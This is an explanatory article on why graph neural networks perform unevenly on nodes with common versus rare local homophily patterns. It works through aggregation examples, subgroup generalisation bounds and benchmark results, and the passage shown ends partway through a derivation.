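# Why graph neural networks perform unevenly across common and rare structural patterns

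## Node classification on graphs and the groups of nodes that are compared

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by links, or edges. The nodes might be papers joined by citations, or products joined by purchases. A GNN represents each node by combining the node's own features with those of its neighbours. One of its main uses is node classification, the task of predicting which of several classes a node belongs to.

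On average, GNNs often classify nodes better than models that have no access to the links. But in many graphs, most nodes have one typical kind of surroundings and a smaller number have different ones, and the same trained model can do well on the typical nodes and badly on the others. Researchers disagree about the reason. Some attribute the gap to a shortage of similar nodes in the training data. Some think that certain neighbourhoods carry little information however common they are, and others attribute the gap to the model itself, either to the way it blends neighbours' features or to its final classifier. The studies are also hard to compare because their definitions of "typical" select different sets of nodes.

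### A citation network with sixty labels

Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), now a standard GNN, in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* and tested it on citation networks. One of these, PubMed, has 19,717 scientific papers and 44,338 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of three classes and has 500 numerical features that record the words it uses. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of citations, so two papers are neighbours if either cites the other. They trained the model using the labels of only 20 papers per class (60 papers, or 0.3% of the network) and tested it on 1,000 others.

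During training the model has every paper's features and links, including those of the test papers, but not the test papers' labels. Training adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit the 60 known labels, and the model then uses the same weights to predict the label of every other paper. Loveland, Heimann and colleagues (2023) used a larger share of labels in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, where they trained on half of the nodes in each graph.

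The GCN classified 79.0% of the PubMed test papers correctly, compared with 71.4% for a neural network that used only each paper's own words. The difference was much larger on Cora, a smaller citation network, where the GCN classified 81.5% correctly and the other network 55.1%.

### One step of aggregation, with numbers

A small example with eight papers, A to H, shows the arithmetic. A to D are about cardiology, and E to H are about genetics. A, B and C form a triangle, with each linked to the other two. A is also linked to D, and D is linked to E and F. E and F are linked to each other, and both are linked to G. H is linked only to G.

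Give each paper two features, the number of times it uses "artery" and the number of times it uses "genome". D has the features (5, 1), which look like cardiology. Its neighbours are A with (6, 0), E with (1, 5) and F with (2, 4). Mean aggregation averages the neighbours feature by feature:

((6 + 1 + 2) / 3, (0 + 5 + 4) / 3) = (3, 3)

D's neighbourhood is evenly split between the two words. By contrast, if B has (5, 0) and C has (5, 2), then A's neighbours B, C and D average (5, 1), so A still looks like a cardiology paper.

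The models use D's own features, (5, 1), differently. The feature-only model, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), takes only (5, 1) as input. The GCN adds a link from each node to itself, so it blends a node's own features with its neighbours'. It gives a neighbour u of node v the weight 1/√((d(u) + 1)(d(v) + 1)), where d is the degree, the number of neighbours a node has. D and its three neighbours all have degree 3, so every weight is 1/4 and the blend is (3.5, 2.5). Elsewhere in a graph the weights differ, and neighbours with many links get smaller ones.

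*Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, which places the node's own features beside the average of its neighbours' features. For D, this gives (5, 1, 3, 3). Both GNNs then multiply the result by trained weights and apply a simple non-linear function. A second layer repeats the procedure on the first layer's output, which brings in information from two links away.

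Loveland and colleagues simplify the two designs to (A + I)XW and (X ‖ AX)W, using sums instead of averages. Here X is the table of node features, A is the table of links, I adds a link from each node to itself, W is the trained weights, and ‖ means "side by side". The first formula applies the same weights to a node and its neighbours, while the second uses separate weights for each, so the model can rely on D's own words and discount those of its neighbours, or do the reverse.

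A model's name is only a rough guide to how it handles a node's own features. In *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) build their MLP, GCN and GraphSAGE on a shared backbone that adds each block's input back to its output. Their GCN therefore has a second route for a node's own features, which the original GCN lacks.

Most of this work uses an MLP as the baseline, since the difference between a GNN's score and an MLP's score on the same nodes estimates what the links contribute. The baseline matters even more when comparing groups than when comparing whole graphs. On Squirrel, one of their test graphs, Loveland and colleagues found that the MLP's own score varied considerably from group to group because some nodes had more informative features, so they reported GNN score minus MLP score. However, a badly trained MLP would make the links seem to contribute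 more than they do. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that a plain MLP can trail a GCN by 20 points of accuracy, and adds a stronger baseline called GLNN, an MLP that learns to reproduce a GNN's predictions using only a node's own features.

### Local and graph-wide homophily

Homophily is the tendency of similar nodes to connect. The local homophily of a node v is the share of its neighbours that have the same class as v:

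h(v) = |{u ∈ N(v) : y(u) = y(v)}| / |N(v)|

N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, y gives a node's class, and the bars count the members of a set. In the eight-paper graph:

- A has three neighbours, B, C and D, all about cardiology, so h(A) = 3/3 = 1.
- E has the neighbours D, F and G, of which F and G share its class, so h(E) = 2/3.
- D has the neighbours A, E and F, of which only A shares its class, so h(D) = 1/3.

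A node's local homophily depends on its own label as well as its neighbors' labels. If D were a genetics paper with the same links, its local homophily would be 2/3.

Two measures describe homophily across the whole graph. Loveland and colleagues use edge homophily, the share of links that join two nodes of the same class. Eight of the ten links among the eight papers do this, so edge homophily is 0.80. Mao and colleagues instead average the local homophily of all the nodes, which gives 0.83 here. The values differ because the average counts every node once, while edge homophily counts a node once for each of its links. Ness and colleagues also use the average, and call a graph homophilic when the average is above 0.5 and heterophilic otherwise. Applied to single nodes, the same threshold makes A and E homophilic and D heterophilic.

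Both measures can mislead when classes differ in size. Platonov, Kuznedelev and colleagues warn in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023) that edge homophily is not meaningful on graphs with unbalanced classes. For example, if 90% of nodes belong to one class and 10% to the other, and links form at random regardless of class, about 82% of links will join nodes of the same class (0.9² + 0.1²). Average local homophily will also be about 82%.

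A graph-wide figure also gives little information about individual nodes. An average of 0.5 could describe a graph in which every node has half its neighbours in its own class, or one in which half the nodes have only same-class neighbours and the other half have none. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about real graphs, where both kinds of neighbourhood routinely occur together.

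### How researchers divide the nodes

The simplest way to divide the nodes is at a homophily ratio of one half. Mao and colleagues call the nodes in the larger group majority nodes and the rest minority nodes. The majority nodes are homophilic in a homophilic graph and heterophilic in a heterophilic one.

A finer method divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ranges of equal width, though some may be almost empty. Loveland and colleagues use four ranges, but on Wisconsin, a small graph of web pages, they left out the upper ones because fewer than three test nodes fell there. Ness and colleagues also start with four but merge any range with less than 1% of the nodes into an adjacent one. They then focus on the rare tail, which is the lowest range in a homophilic graph and the highest in a heterophilic one.

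All these divisions require the true classes of a node and its neighbours, test nodes included. They are tools for a researcher who already has the answers. Other divisions need no test labels. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, who suspected that distance from the training nodes causes errors, grouped test nodes in three ways:

- by aggregated-feature distance. They averaged features over each node and its neighbours, twice in a row, and measured how far each test node's result lay from that of the nearest training node.
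- by path length, the smallest number of links between a test node and any training node.
- by centrality, for which they tried four measures. Degree is one. Closeness is high for nodes a short way from all others, betweenness for nodes that lie on many shortest paths between others, and PageRank for nodes that a random walk along the links visits often.

In each case they sorted the test nodes and split them into five groups of equal size, so no group is rarer than another. A node in the last group is remote or peripheral, but it doesn't necessarily have an uncommon pattern of neighbours.

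In the eight-paper example, a node can be typical under one definition and unusual under another. Suppose A and E are labelled. D is the only paper with local homophily below one half, but its degree is typical, since it is one of five papers with three neighbours. It is one link from a labelled paper and has the highest betweenness, because every path between the cardiology triangle and the genetics papers runs through it. H's only neighbour shares its class, so its local homophily is 1 and it belongs to the majority by that measure. But H has the lowest degree in the graph and is the only paper two links from a labelled one.

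Even the two kinds of distance give different results for D. B and D are both one link from A. But if G is at (0, 6) and we average each paper's coordinates once with those of its neighbours, giving each equal weight, B lies 0.1 from the nearest labelled paper and D lies 2.1 away. The labelled paper nearest to D is then E, which belongs to the other class.

### How mixed the benchmark graphs are

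Ness and colleagues tested their models on five graphs: PubMed, ogbn-arxiv, arxiv-year, Roman-empire and Amazon-ratings. The ogbn-arxiv graph is a citation network of 169,343 papers with subject areas as classes. The arxiv-year graph has the same papers and links, but uses the year of publication as the class. Roman-empire and Amazon-ratings come from Platonov and colleagues. In Roman-empire, the nodes are the words of the English Wikipedia article on the Roman Empire, divided into 18 classes, and two words are linked if one follows the other or depends on it grammatically. In Amazon-ratings, the nodes are products, the links join products that customers often buy together, and the five classes are bands of average customer rating.

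The table gives the percentage of nodes in each range of local homophily, from the counts that Ness and colleagues report.

| Graph | Average local homophily | 0 to under 0.25 | 0.25 to under 0.5 | 0.5 to under 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 0.79 | 13.7 | 2.7 | 9.6 | 74.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.64 | 17.9 | 12.1 | 21.1 | 48.9 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 38.6 | 27.1 | 22.2 | 12.0 |
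| arxiv-year | 0.29 | 56.1 | 19.6 | 11.4 | 12.9 |
| Roman-empire | 0.05 | 89.6 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.4 |

PubMed is strongly homophilic, but about one paper in seven has less than a quarter of its neighbours in its own class. Roman-empire comes closest to a single pattern. Only 81 of its 22,662 words have at least three quarters of their neighbours in their own class, so Ness and colleagues merged the top two homophily ranges for that graph. Amazon-ratings hardly has a typical pattern, since splitting its nodes at a homophily of one half puts a third of them in the minority.

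The two versions of the arXiv graph show that homophily depends on the labels as much as on the links. When the classes are subjects, 70% of the papers have a local homophily of at least 0.5, but when the classes are years, 76% have a local homophily below 0.5. At least 45% of the papers must therefore be homophilic under the subject labels and heterophilic under the year labels, even though the links and features are the same in both versions.

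The rare tail is also not always the rarest range. On PubMed the tail holds 13.7% of the papers, while the range just above it holds 2.7%, the least of the four. A PubMed paper with a third of its neighbours in its own class, like D, falls in that smallest range. It is a minority node if the cut is at one half, but it is outside the rare tail. Degree is probably part of the reason. A node with one neighbour can only have a local homophily of 0 or 1, and a node with two can only have 0, 0.5 or 1, so nodes of low degree collect at the ends of the scale. *Revisiting the Message Passing in Heterophilous Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports an average of 2.9 neighbours per word in Roman-empire, so most nodes there have very few possible values. Comparing homophily groups can therefore partly mean comparing nodes with few neighbours to nodes with many.

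### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the classes in a group

Accuracy is the share of nodes that a model classifies correctly. It can be misleadingly high when one class dominates. If a group has 90 nodes in class X and 10 in class Y, a model that always predicts X is 90% accurate but misclassifies every node in Y.

The F1 score is stricter. For each class, it combines precision (P), the share of nodes assigned to the class that belong to it, with recall (R), the share of the class's nodes that the model finds: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over the classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. The model that always predicts X has an F1 of 0.95 on X and 0 on Y, and a macro-F1 of 0.47. Loveland and colleagues chose F1 because a group of nodes can have classes of very unequal size even when the whole graph does not.

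Macro-F1 does not remove the problem entirely. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of class X nodes and 50% of class Y nodes, regardless of their neighbourhood. In a group with 80 nodes of X and 20 of Y, its accuracy is 82% and its macro-F1 is 0.71. In a group with 20 nodes of X and 80 of Y, these fall to 58% and 0.56, only because more of the nodes belong to the harder class.

Ness and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the classes in the rare tail to match their shares of the whole test set, while keeping the model's pattern of right and wrong answers within each class. This closes the gap completely in the invented example, and it can reverse a result in real data. On arxiv-year, the MLP's accuracy was 12.4 points higher on the rare tail than on the whole test set, while its macro-F1 was 2.8 points lower. After reweighting, its accuracy on the tail was also lower than on the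 whole test set, by 1.7 points.

Reweighting cannot help when a class is missing from a group, which happens on Roman-empire, with its 18 classes of uneven size. Ness and colleagues average F1 over only the classes present in each group, so a perfect model always scores 1. As a result, two macro-F1 scores from the same graph may average over different sets of classes.

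## The view that accuracy falls with distance from the labelled nodes

A classifier learns from labelled nodes, so it should do best on nodes that resemble them. Ma and colleagues turned this idea into a theory of why GNNs perform unevenly. They argue that a GNN classifies a group of test nodes poorly when the group's features, after aggregation, lie far from those of every labelled node. If they are right, a node with unusual surroundings is hard to classify only because no labelled node resembles it, and labelling a few similar nodes should help.

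Suppose a test paper and a labelled paper have almost the same word counts after averaging over their neighbours. The classifier receives only those averages, so it gives both papers almost the same scores. If papers with similar averages usually belong to the same class, an answer that is right for the labelled paper is probably right for the test paper too. Both inferences get weaker as the distance between the averages grows. Neither requires neighbours to share a class, so under this theory a GNN can do well on a heterophilic graph, as long as the test nodes have close labelled counterparts.

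### What a PAC-Bayesian bound guarantees

Ma and colleagues support the argument with a PAC-Bayesian bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The bound guarantees that, with high probability, a model's test error is no more than its training error plus a penalty.

To calculate the penalty, the theorist chooses a "prior", which spreads probability over all the classifiers the model could become, without using the training labels. A "posterior" then spreads probability around the classifier that training produced. The penalty grows with the distance between the two, because a classifier that moved far from the prior to fit the labels may have memorised them. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the general theorem leaves both choices open, and that a bound is tight and useful only if the theorist chooses the prior and posterior carefully.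 Ma and colleagues centre their prior on weights of zero, so large trained weights increase the penalty.

Their bound differs from the standard ones in that it applies to any chosen group of unlabelled nodes. The price is an extra penalty for how much worse the prior's classifiers do on that group than on the labelled nodes. They limit this penalty using the group's distance from the labelled nodes:

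ε = max over j in V(m) of [ min over i in V(0) of ‖g(i) − g(j)‖ ]

V(m) is the test group, V(0) is the set of labelled nodes and g gives a node's aggregated features. ε is the largest of the distances from each test node to its nearest labelled node. In the eight-paper example, where A and E are labelled, B is 0.1 from the nearest labelled paper and D is 2.1 away. The group {B, D} therefore has ε = 2.1, so a single distant node determines the value for the whole group.

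The bound for a GNN is:

test error on V(m) ≤ training margin error + O( cKε + bSε^(2/L) / ((γ/8)^(2/L) N^α) + 1/N^(1−2α) + R/N^(2α) )

The training margin error is the share of labelled nodes that the model gets wrong, or gets right with a lead of no more than γ over the next class. N is the number of labelled nodes, α is a constant between 0 and 1/4, and O(...) hides constant factors. The penalty terms work as follows:

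- cKε covers the risk that a test node and its nearest labelled node have different class probabilities. K is the number of classes and c is the fastest rate at which the probabilities can change as the aggregated features change. If c is 0.1 in the two-class example, this term is 0.02 for B alone and 0.42 for D alone. Extra labels reduce it only if they land closer to the group.
- The term with S penalises complexity. S is the sum of the squared weights, b is the width of the widest hidden layer and L is the number of layers in the classifier. Distance makes this penalty larger and extra labels make it smaller, but slowly. With α below 1/4, halving it through labels alone takes more than 16 times as many.
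- The last two terms do not contain ε, and they also shrink as N grows. R is a logarithm that depends on the size of the features and weights, the margin, and the chance that the guarantee fails.

The distance has no natural unit. If every feature were ten times larger, ε would be ten times larger and c ten times smaller, which leaves cKε unchanged. Comparing distances between groups makes sense within one graph, but not across graphs.

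### Which assumptions are demanding

Ma and colleagues assume that a node's class probabilities depend only on its aggregated features and change smoothly with them. They also assume that the nodes' labels are independent given those features. Some assumption about how labels relate to features is unavoidable, because otherwise the test group's labels could follow any rule. But the first assumption is restrictive for rare patterns, since it requires two nodes with the same aggregated features to have the same class probabilities, even if only one of them has neighbours from its own class. Mao and colleagues later extended the bound to include differences in local homophily.

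Ma and colleagues also assume that the labelled nodes represent the test group evenly. Each labelled node has a "near set", the members of the test group within a distance ε of it, and these sets must not overlap and must all be the same size. The group {B, D} meets this condition, since B is near only A and D is near only E. Adding F violates this condition because F's averages are identical to E's, so E then has two test papers in its near set and A has one.

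The condition cannot hold exactly in Ma and colleagues' main experiments, because groups of 200 test nodes cannot be divided evenly among 60, 120 or 140 labelled nodes. They say that the condition is stronger than necessary, and that it would be enough for most test nodes to have close labelled representatives in proportion. Even this looser version rules out a training set in which a few labelled nodes represent most of the group.

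The assumption of "concentrated loss differences" is the hardest to check. It concerns classifiers that are drawn at random from the prior and have weights too large for the two-step argument to cover. Ma and colleagues assume that these classifiers almost never do worse on the test group than on the labelled nodes by more than cKε plus a small amount that shrinks as N grows. For these classifiers, this assumption is close to assuming the conclusion. It holds trivially if all the nodes are independent draws from one distribution, but the theory was meant to go beyond that case. Ma and colleagues also describe a simple two-class example where the assumption holds if the labelled nodes are well spread out and each test node is close to its labelled partner.

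The other conditions are milder. Features and weights must stay within fixed limits, and the GNN must keep aggregation separate from its trained classifier. Ma and colleagues count SGC and APPNP as having this separation. The GCN does not have it, and neither does the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

### Accuracy from the nearest group to the farthest

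Ma and colleagues tested this prediction by training a GCN, a GAT, SGC, APPNP and an MLP on Cora, PubMed and Citeseer, a citation network with six classes. They drew 20 labelled nodes per class at random, plus 500 nodes for deciding when to stop training and 1,000 test nodes, and repeated this 40 times. They compared accuracy across their five groups, ordered from nearest to farthest by aggregated-feature distance.

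Accuracy fell as distance increased for all four GNNs on all three networks, except for APPNP on Cora. GCN and GAT showed the pattern even though the theorem does not strictly cover them. The pattern also appeared on two networks of Amazon products. GCN and GraphSAGE showed it on ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products, a large product network, with a finer division into 20 groups.

Grouping by shortest path gave a similar but coarser result. On ogbn-arxiv, 60% of the papers are in the training set, so most test papers are the same distance, one link, from a labelled paper. Accuracy there dropped only in the last two of the 20 groups. On most graphs, accuracy showed no steady trend with degree or the other centrality measures. *On the Topology Awareness and Generalization Performance of Graph Neural Networks* (Su and Wu, 2024) also found that accuracy tended to fall as path length increased. It tested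 GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GCNII, a GCN variant designed for many layers, on five citation and co-author networks.

The MLP's accuracy also fell with distance, even though the MLP never uses aggregated features and so should not be directly affected by the distance between them. Ma and colleagues suspected that linked papers use similar words, which would mean that a paper close to a labelled one after aggregation is usually close to it before aggregation too. They tested this by adding independent random noise to every node's features, with an overall size five times that of the original features by their formula. The GNNs' accuracy still fell with distance on all three citation networks. The MLP's decline disappeared on Cora and PubMed and became less sharp on Citeseer.

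So at least part of the pattern in the original data has nothing to do with aggregation. Nodes whose own words are unlike those of any labelled node are hard for any model to classify. The noisy data give better evidence that aggregated-feature distance tracks something specific to GNNs, but degree could produce some of the remaining decline. Averaging cancels more noise for a node with many neighbours than for a node with few, so nodes with few neighbours will tend to be both farther from the labelled nodes and harder to classify.

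These comparisons are between different nodes, and the distant ones may be hard to classify for a reason other than distance. D, for example, has mixed neighbours, so its averages, (3.5, 2.5), lie between those of the cardiology and genetics papers. This puts it far from both labelled papers, but it also makes its class ambiguous. A labelled paper with the same averages would remove the distance but not necessarily the ambiguity.

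### Changing which nodes have labels

A better test than comparing different test nodes is to keep the graph the same and change the training set. Su and Wu drew 30 random training sets, each with five nodes per class, and ranked them by the average path length from the labelled nodes to the rest of the graph. On Cora, the GCN averaged 65.4% accuracy with the ten most distant training sets and 71.4% with the ten closest. Across four GNNs on Cora and Citeseer, the closest sets scored 3.2 to 10.8 points higher. The closest sets probably also contain more well-connected nodes, however, so distance may not explain the whole difference.

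They also chose training nodes deliberately, labelling only 0.5% of the nodes in each graph, or about 14 papers in Cora. Their method starts with the node of highest degree and then favours nodes far from those already chosen, so that the labels spread across the graph. On Cora it raised the GCN's accuracy from 37.1% with random selection to 49.0%, and the largest difference in accuracy between path-length groups fell from 13.2 points to 8.2. Favouring nodes with high PageRank did nearly as well on Cora, at 47.9%. On a network of computer science co-authors, PageRank selection gave 55.5%, slightly worse than the 57.8% from random selection, while spreading the labels out gave 61.8%.

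Central training nodes can do harm when only one class has them. For one class, Ma and colleagues took 15 of the 20 training nodes from the most central 10% of its nodes. For every other class, they took 15 of the 20 from the least central 10%. They measured the false positive rate, the share of nodes from other classes that a model wrongly assigns to the chosen class, and compared it with the rate under uniform selection.

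The favoured class's false positive rate rose much more for the GNNs than for the MLP. Ma and colleagues repeated the test with each class in turn on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, using all four centrality measures, and found the same in almost every setting. They attribute this to aggregation, after which more test nodes lie close to the central training nodes and so take on their label. The MLP, a useful control because it had the same training nodes, did not show a similar trend. But the design moves one class towards the centre and all the others towards the edge at the same time, so it cannot show how much each change contributes.

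### Why the bound cannot rank the groups

The theorem sets an upper bound on each group's error, so even if every assumption held, it would not prove that more distant groups do worse. One group could have a bound of 30% and a true error of 25%, while a more distant group has a bound of 50% and a true error of 10%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis compares only upper bounds, and that these do not yet match how GNNs perform in practice. The claim that accuracy falls with distance therefore rests on the experiments.

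Su and Wu tried to close this gap. Their first theorem gives a ceiling like Ma and colleagues' but works with any measure of structural distance, such as path length. It also includes a factor for distortion, which is how unevenly the GNN stretches those distances in its internal representation. They do not state an assumption about near sets, but their proof replaces the loss at each test node's nearest labelled node with the average loss over all labelled nodes. That step is valid only if representation is balanced or the training loss is close to zero everywhere.

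Their second theorem goes further and states that, if one group is sufficiently farther from the labelled nodes than another, its true error is at least as high. The proof doesn't establish this. It requires the loss to grow at some minimum positive rate as a node moves away from its nearest labelled node. Su and Wu derive this rate from smoothness, but smoothness only limits how fast the loss can grow. In a region where every node has the same class and the model classifies them all correctly, the loss need not grow at all. The proof also applies the distance of a group's farthest node to every node in the group, which is valid for an upper bound on the error but not for a lower bound.

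*Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) extends the subgroup bounds to cover test nodes from a different environment than the training nodes. It adds a penalty for differences in the classes of a node's heterophilic neighbours, so a group's distance from the training data no longer depends on feature distance alone.

### Newer bounds on average error

Several results from 2025 and 2026 relax the older assumptions, but they bound the average error over all nodes instead of the error of a chosen group. Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction*, allow for dependence between nodes and cover a wider range of GNNs. They measure distance between computation trees, which record the neighbours, and neighbours of neighbours, that a GNN draws on for a node. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks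 on Inductive Node Classification* (2025) covers GCNs that classify nodes arriving after training. Keriven and Viegas (2026), in *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph*, study a model that learns from one graph and predicts on new ones. The review *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also defines the error to be bounded as an average over every node in the graph.

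*Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original idea of distance. Its bound requires no assumption about the distribution that produced the data, and it holds for random splits into training and test nodes. The bound depends on how far the features of a class's training nodes would have to move, on average, to match those of its test nodes, and on how sharply the classifier's scores change between nearby points.

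Park and colleagues tested whether bounds predict the real gap between training and test error by training 18 versions of each of five GNNs on nine graphs. Their own bound rose with the gap in 44 of the 45 combinations of model and graph. For GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, an older PAC-Bayesian bound, not the one from Ma and colleagues, tended to be higher for versions with a smaller gap on all nine graphs.

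They also show that distance can shrink without making classification easier. In SGC, each extra round of aggregation lowers the upper bound on the distance between any two groups of nodes, except for a term that depends on their degrees. This brings test nodes closer to training nodes of the same class, but it also brings the classes closer to each other.

A bound on average error can hold even when the error in a small group is very high. The GCN's error on PubMed was 21%, and the rare tail holds 13.7% of the papers. A guarantee of at most 21% average error could still hold if the model misclassified every paper in the tail.

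## The view that training under-represents some neighbour-label patterns

In the theory of Ma et al., a node is hard to classify when no labelled node resembles it. Mao et al. and Loveland et al. argue that resemblance can itself cause errors, because after aggregation a node with unusual surroundings may look just like many labelled nodes of a different class. A GNN learns how neighbours usually relate to class in its training graph, then applies that rule everywhere, including to nodes that don't follow it. Ness et al., who question this explanation, compare the behaviour it describes to that of an image classifier that learns to recognise objects by their usual backgrounds.

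### An example with two kinds of neighbourhood

Suppose a large graph has two classes of equal size. Each node has one feature, which averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Every node has 20 neighbours. For 90% of the nodes, 16 of the 20 neighbours share the node's class, so their local homophily is 0.8. For the other 10%, only 4 do, so their local homophily is 0.2.

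A feature-only model can predict the first class whenever a node's own feature is above zero. It will be right for 84.1% of the nodes in each group, which is the chance that a normally distributed value is no more than one standard deviation below its mean.

Now replace each node's feature with the average of its neighbours' features. For nodes in the first class, the expected averages are:

- majority nodes: (16 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 20 = 0.6
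- minority nodes: (4 × 1 + 16 × (−1)) / 20 = −0.6

Averaging 20 values also shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√20, or about 0.22. The majority average is therefore 2.7 standard deviations above zero, and the minority average is equally far below it. If the model still uses zero as its threshold, it gets nearly every majority node right and nearly every minority node wrong.

| Model | Majority nodes | Minority nodes | All nodes |
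|---|---|---|---|
| Own feature, cut at zero | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Neighbours' average, cut at zero | 99.6% | 0.4% | 89.7% |

Better training would not fix this. A node whose neighbours average 0.6 is either a majority node of the first class or a minority node of the second, and majority nodes are nine times as common. The best prediction from the neighbours' average alone is therefore the first class. Misclassifying minority nodes also adds little to the training error, because there are so few of them. *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar point about highly homophilic graphs, where leaving a few nodes unfitted raises the training error only slightly.

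The minority score of 0.4% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A minority node's neighbours strongly indicate its class, but the model almost always predicts the opposite class. If it could distinguish which pattern a node follows, it could reverse its rule for the minority and score 99.6% in both groups.

Which group does worse depends on how common each pattern is. If half the nodes followed each pattern, the neighbours' average would carry no information about class. If minority nodes became the larger group, the best rule would reverse, and the former majority would get the 0.4%. So labelling more minority nodes does not help a model that uses only this average. The distance theory, by contrast, implies that a few similar labelled nodes should make a rare node easier to classify.

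### The two-pattern model behind the example

The example is a simple case of CSBM-S, Mao and colleagues' extension of the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which generates random graphs whose nodes have features. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) analysed a CSBM with two classes and one pattern, in which two nodes link with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't. In that model, the difference between the two classes' neighbourhoods depends on the size of p − q, not its sign. A GNN can therefore do well on a heterophilic graph if every node is heterophilic in the same way.

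CSBM-S allows two patterns in one graph:

- A node in class i draws its features from a normal distribution with mean μ(i) and the same spread in every direction.
- With probability Pr(homo), the node follows the homophilic pattern. It links to nodes of its own class with probability p1 and to others with probability q1, where p1 > q1.
- Otherwise it follows the heterophilic pattern, with probabilities p2 and q2, where p2 < q2.
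- The sums p1 + q1 and p2 + q2 are equal, so both kinds of node have the same expected degree.

In the example, the class means are +1 and −1, p1 is four times q1, q2 is four times p2, and Pr(homo) is 0.9. The example simplifies CSBM-S only by giving every node exactly 20 neighbours instead of letting the number vary. Mao and colleagues do not specify which probability applies to a link between a homophilic node and a heterophilic one, but their analysis depends only on the expected mix of each node's neighbours.

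A class 1 node's expected aggregated features are (pμ(1) + qμ(2)) / (p + q), where p and q are the probabilities for the node's own pattern. Its expected local homophily h is p / (p + q). Within one pattern, aggregation therefore multiplies the difference between the class means by 2h − 1. *Understanding GNNs and Homophily in Dynamic Node Classification* (2025) derives the same factor for GCN layers on graphs that change over time. In the example, the factor is 0.6 for the majority and −0.6 for the minority, so aggregation separates the classes equally well in both groups, but in opposite directions.

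Mao and colleagues also work out how many neighbours a node needs before its aggregated features are easier to classify than its own. When the nodes of both classes follow one pattern, a node needs more than ((p + q) / (p − q))² neighbours. That is about 2.8 in the example, so three are enough. Separating homophilic nodes of one class from heterophilic nodes of the other takes more than ((p1 + q1) / (p1 − q2))² neighbours, which is 100 when p1 = 0.9, q1 = 0.1 and q2 = 0.8. In the example, p1 equals q2, so the two sets of nodes have the same aggregated features and no number of neighbours can separate them.

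Mao and colleagues checked this by fitting a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the aggregated features of simulated graphs with 500 nodes. In one setting, it classified 74.7% of nodes correctly when all of them were homophilic and 79.6% when all were heterophilic, but only 60.8% when the graph mixed the two. They trained and scored the classifier on the same nodes, using every node's label, so a shortage of labels cannot explain the drop. The effect was weaker in some other settings, where the score for the mixed graph fell between those for the two unmixed graphs.

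### Adding homophily to the bound

Ma and colleagues assumed that two nodes with the same aggregated features have the same class probabilities. The example violates this assumption as badly as possible, since a majority node and a minority node can both have an average of 0.6 and almost certainly belong to different classes. Mao and colleagues replace it with a lemma that limits how far the probabilities can differ. If nodes u and v have the same aggregated features f, then

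|P(y(u) = 1 | f) − P(y(v) = 1 | f)| ≤ (ρ² / (√(2π) σ)) × |h(u) − h(v)|

Here ρ is the distance between the class means before aggregation and σ is the spread of the aggregated features. The lemma assumes that the classes are equally common and that the spread is the same for all nodes. Mao and colleagues infer that two nodes with similar features and similar homophily probably share a class "and vice versa". The converse does not follow, because the lemma sets only an upper limit on the difference in class probabilities, and nodes with very different homophily can still have similar class probabilities.

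The lemma also fails for extreme features. For two nodes with homophily of 0.51 and 0.49, the example's values give a limit of about 0.14 on the difference in their class probabilities. But as their shared aggregated feature grows, the probability of class 1 approaches 1 for the first node and 0 for the second. A corrected version would need to cap the size of the features. Its limit would still rise in proportion to the difference in homophily, so the main idea would still hold.

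The lemma changes one part of Ma and colleagues' bound. Their penalty for distance, cKε, becomes

(Kρ / (√(2π) σ)) × (ε + ρ |h(tr) − h(m)|)

where K and ε are as before, h(tr) is the homophily of the training nodes and h(m) is that of the test group. The other terms stay the same. In the example, a random training set has an average homophily of 0.74 (90% of nodes at 0.8 and 10% at 0.2). The majority differs from it by 0.06 and the minority by 0.54, which is nine times as much. Even if every minority node had a labelled node with identical aggregated features, so that ε was zero, its penalty would remain.

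This captures something that distance alone misses, but the new bound has most of the old one's weaknesses. It relies on the same assumptions about near sets and loss differences, and it still does not imply that the group with the higher bound does worse. It also gives all the training nodes a single homophily level, although Mao and colleagues stress that a random training set contains both patterns, just as the test set does. A single level does not show whether the training set has a few minority nodes or none.

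### When a shift in homophily reverses the prediction

Loveland and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by solving for a GNN's weights exactly. They use the simplified GCN from earlier, (A + I)XW, with two classes. Every training node has d neighbours, and a share h of them belong to its own class. Each node's features lean towards its own class by a fixed amount, with no random noise.

To follow the derivation, count a lean towards class 1 as +1 and a lean towards class 2 as −1. The GNN adds up the leans of a node and its neighbours. For a class 1 training node, the total is

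s = 1 + hd − (1 − h)d = 1 + d(2h − 1)

The 1 comes from the node itself, hd from the neighbours in its class and −(1 − h)d from the rest. A class 2 training node has a total of −s. Training sets the weights so that a total of s produces the scores [1, 0] and a total of −s produces [0, 1]. Because the model is linear, any other total x produces

[(1 + x/s) / 2, (1 − x/s) / 2]

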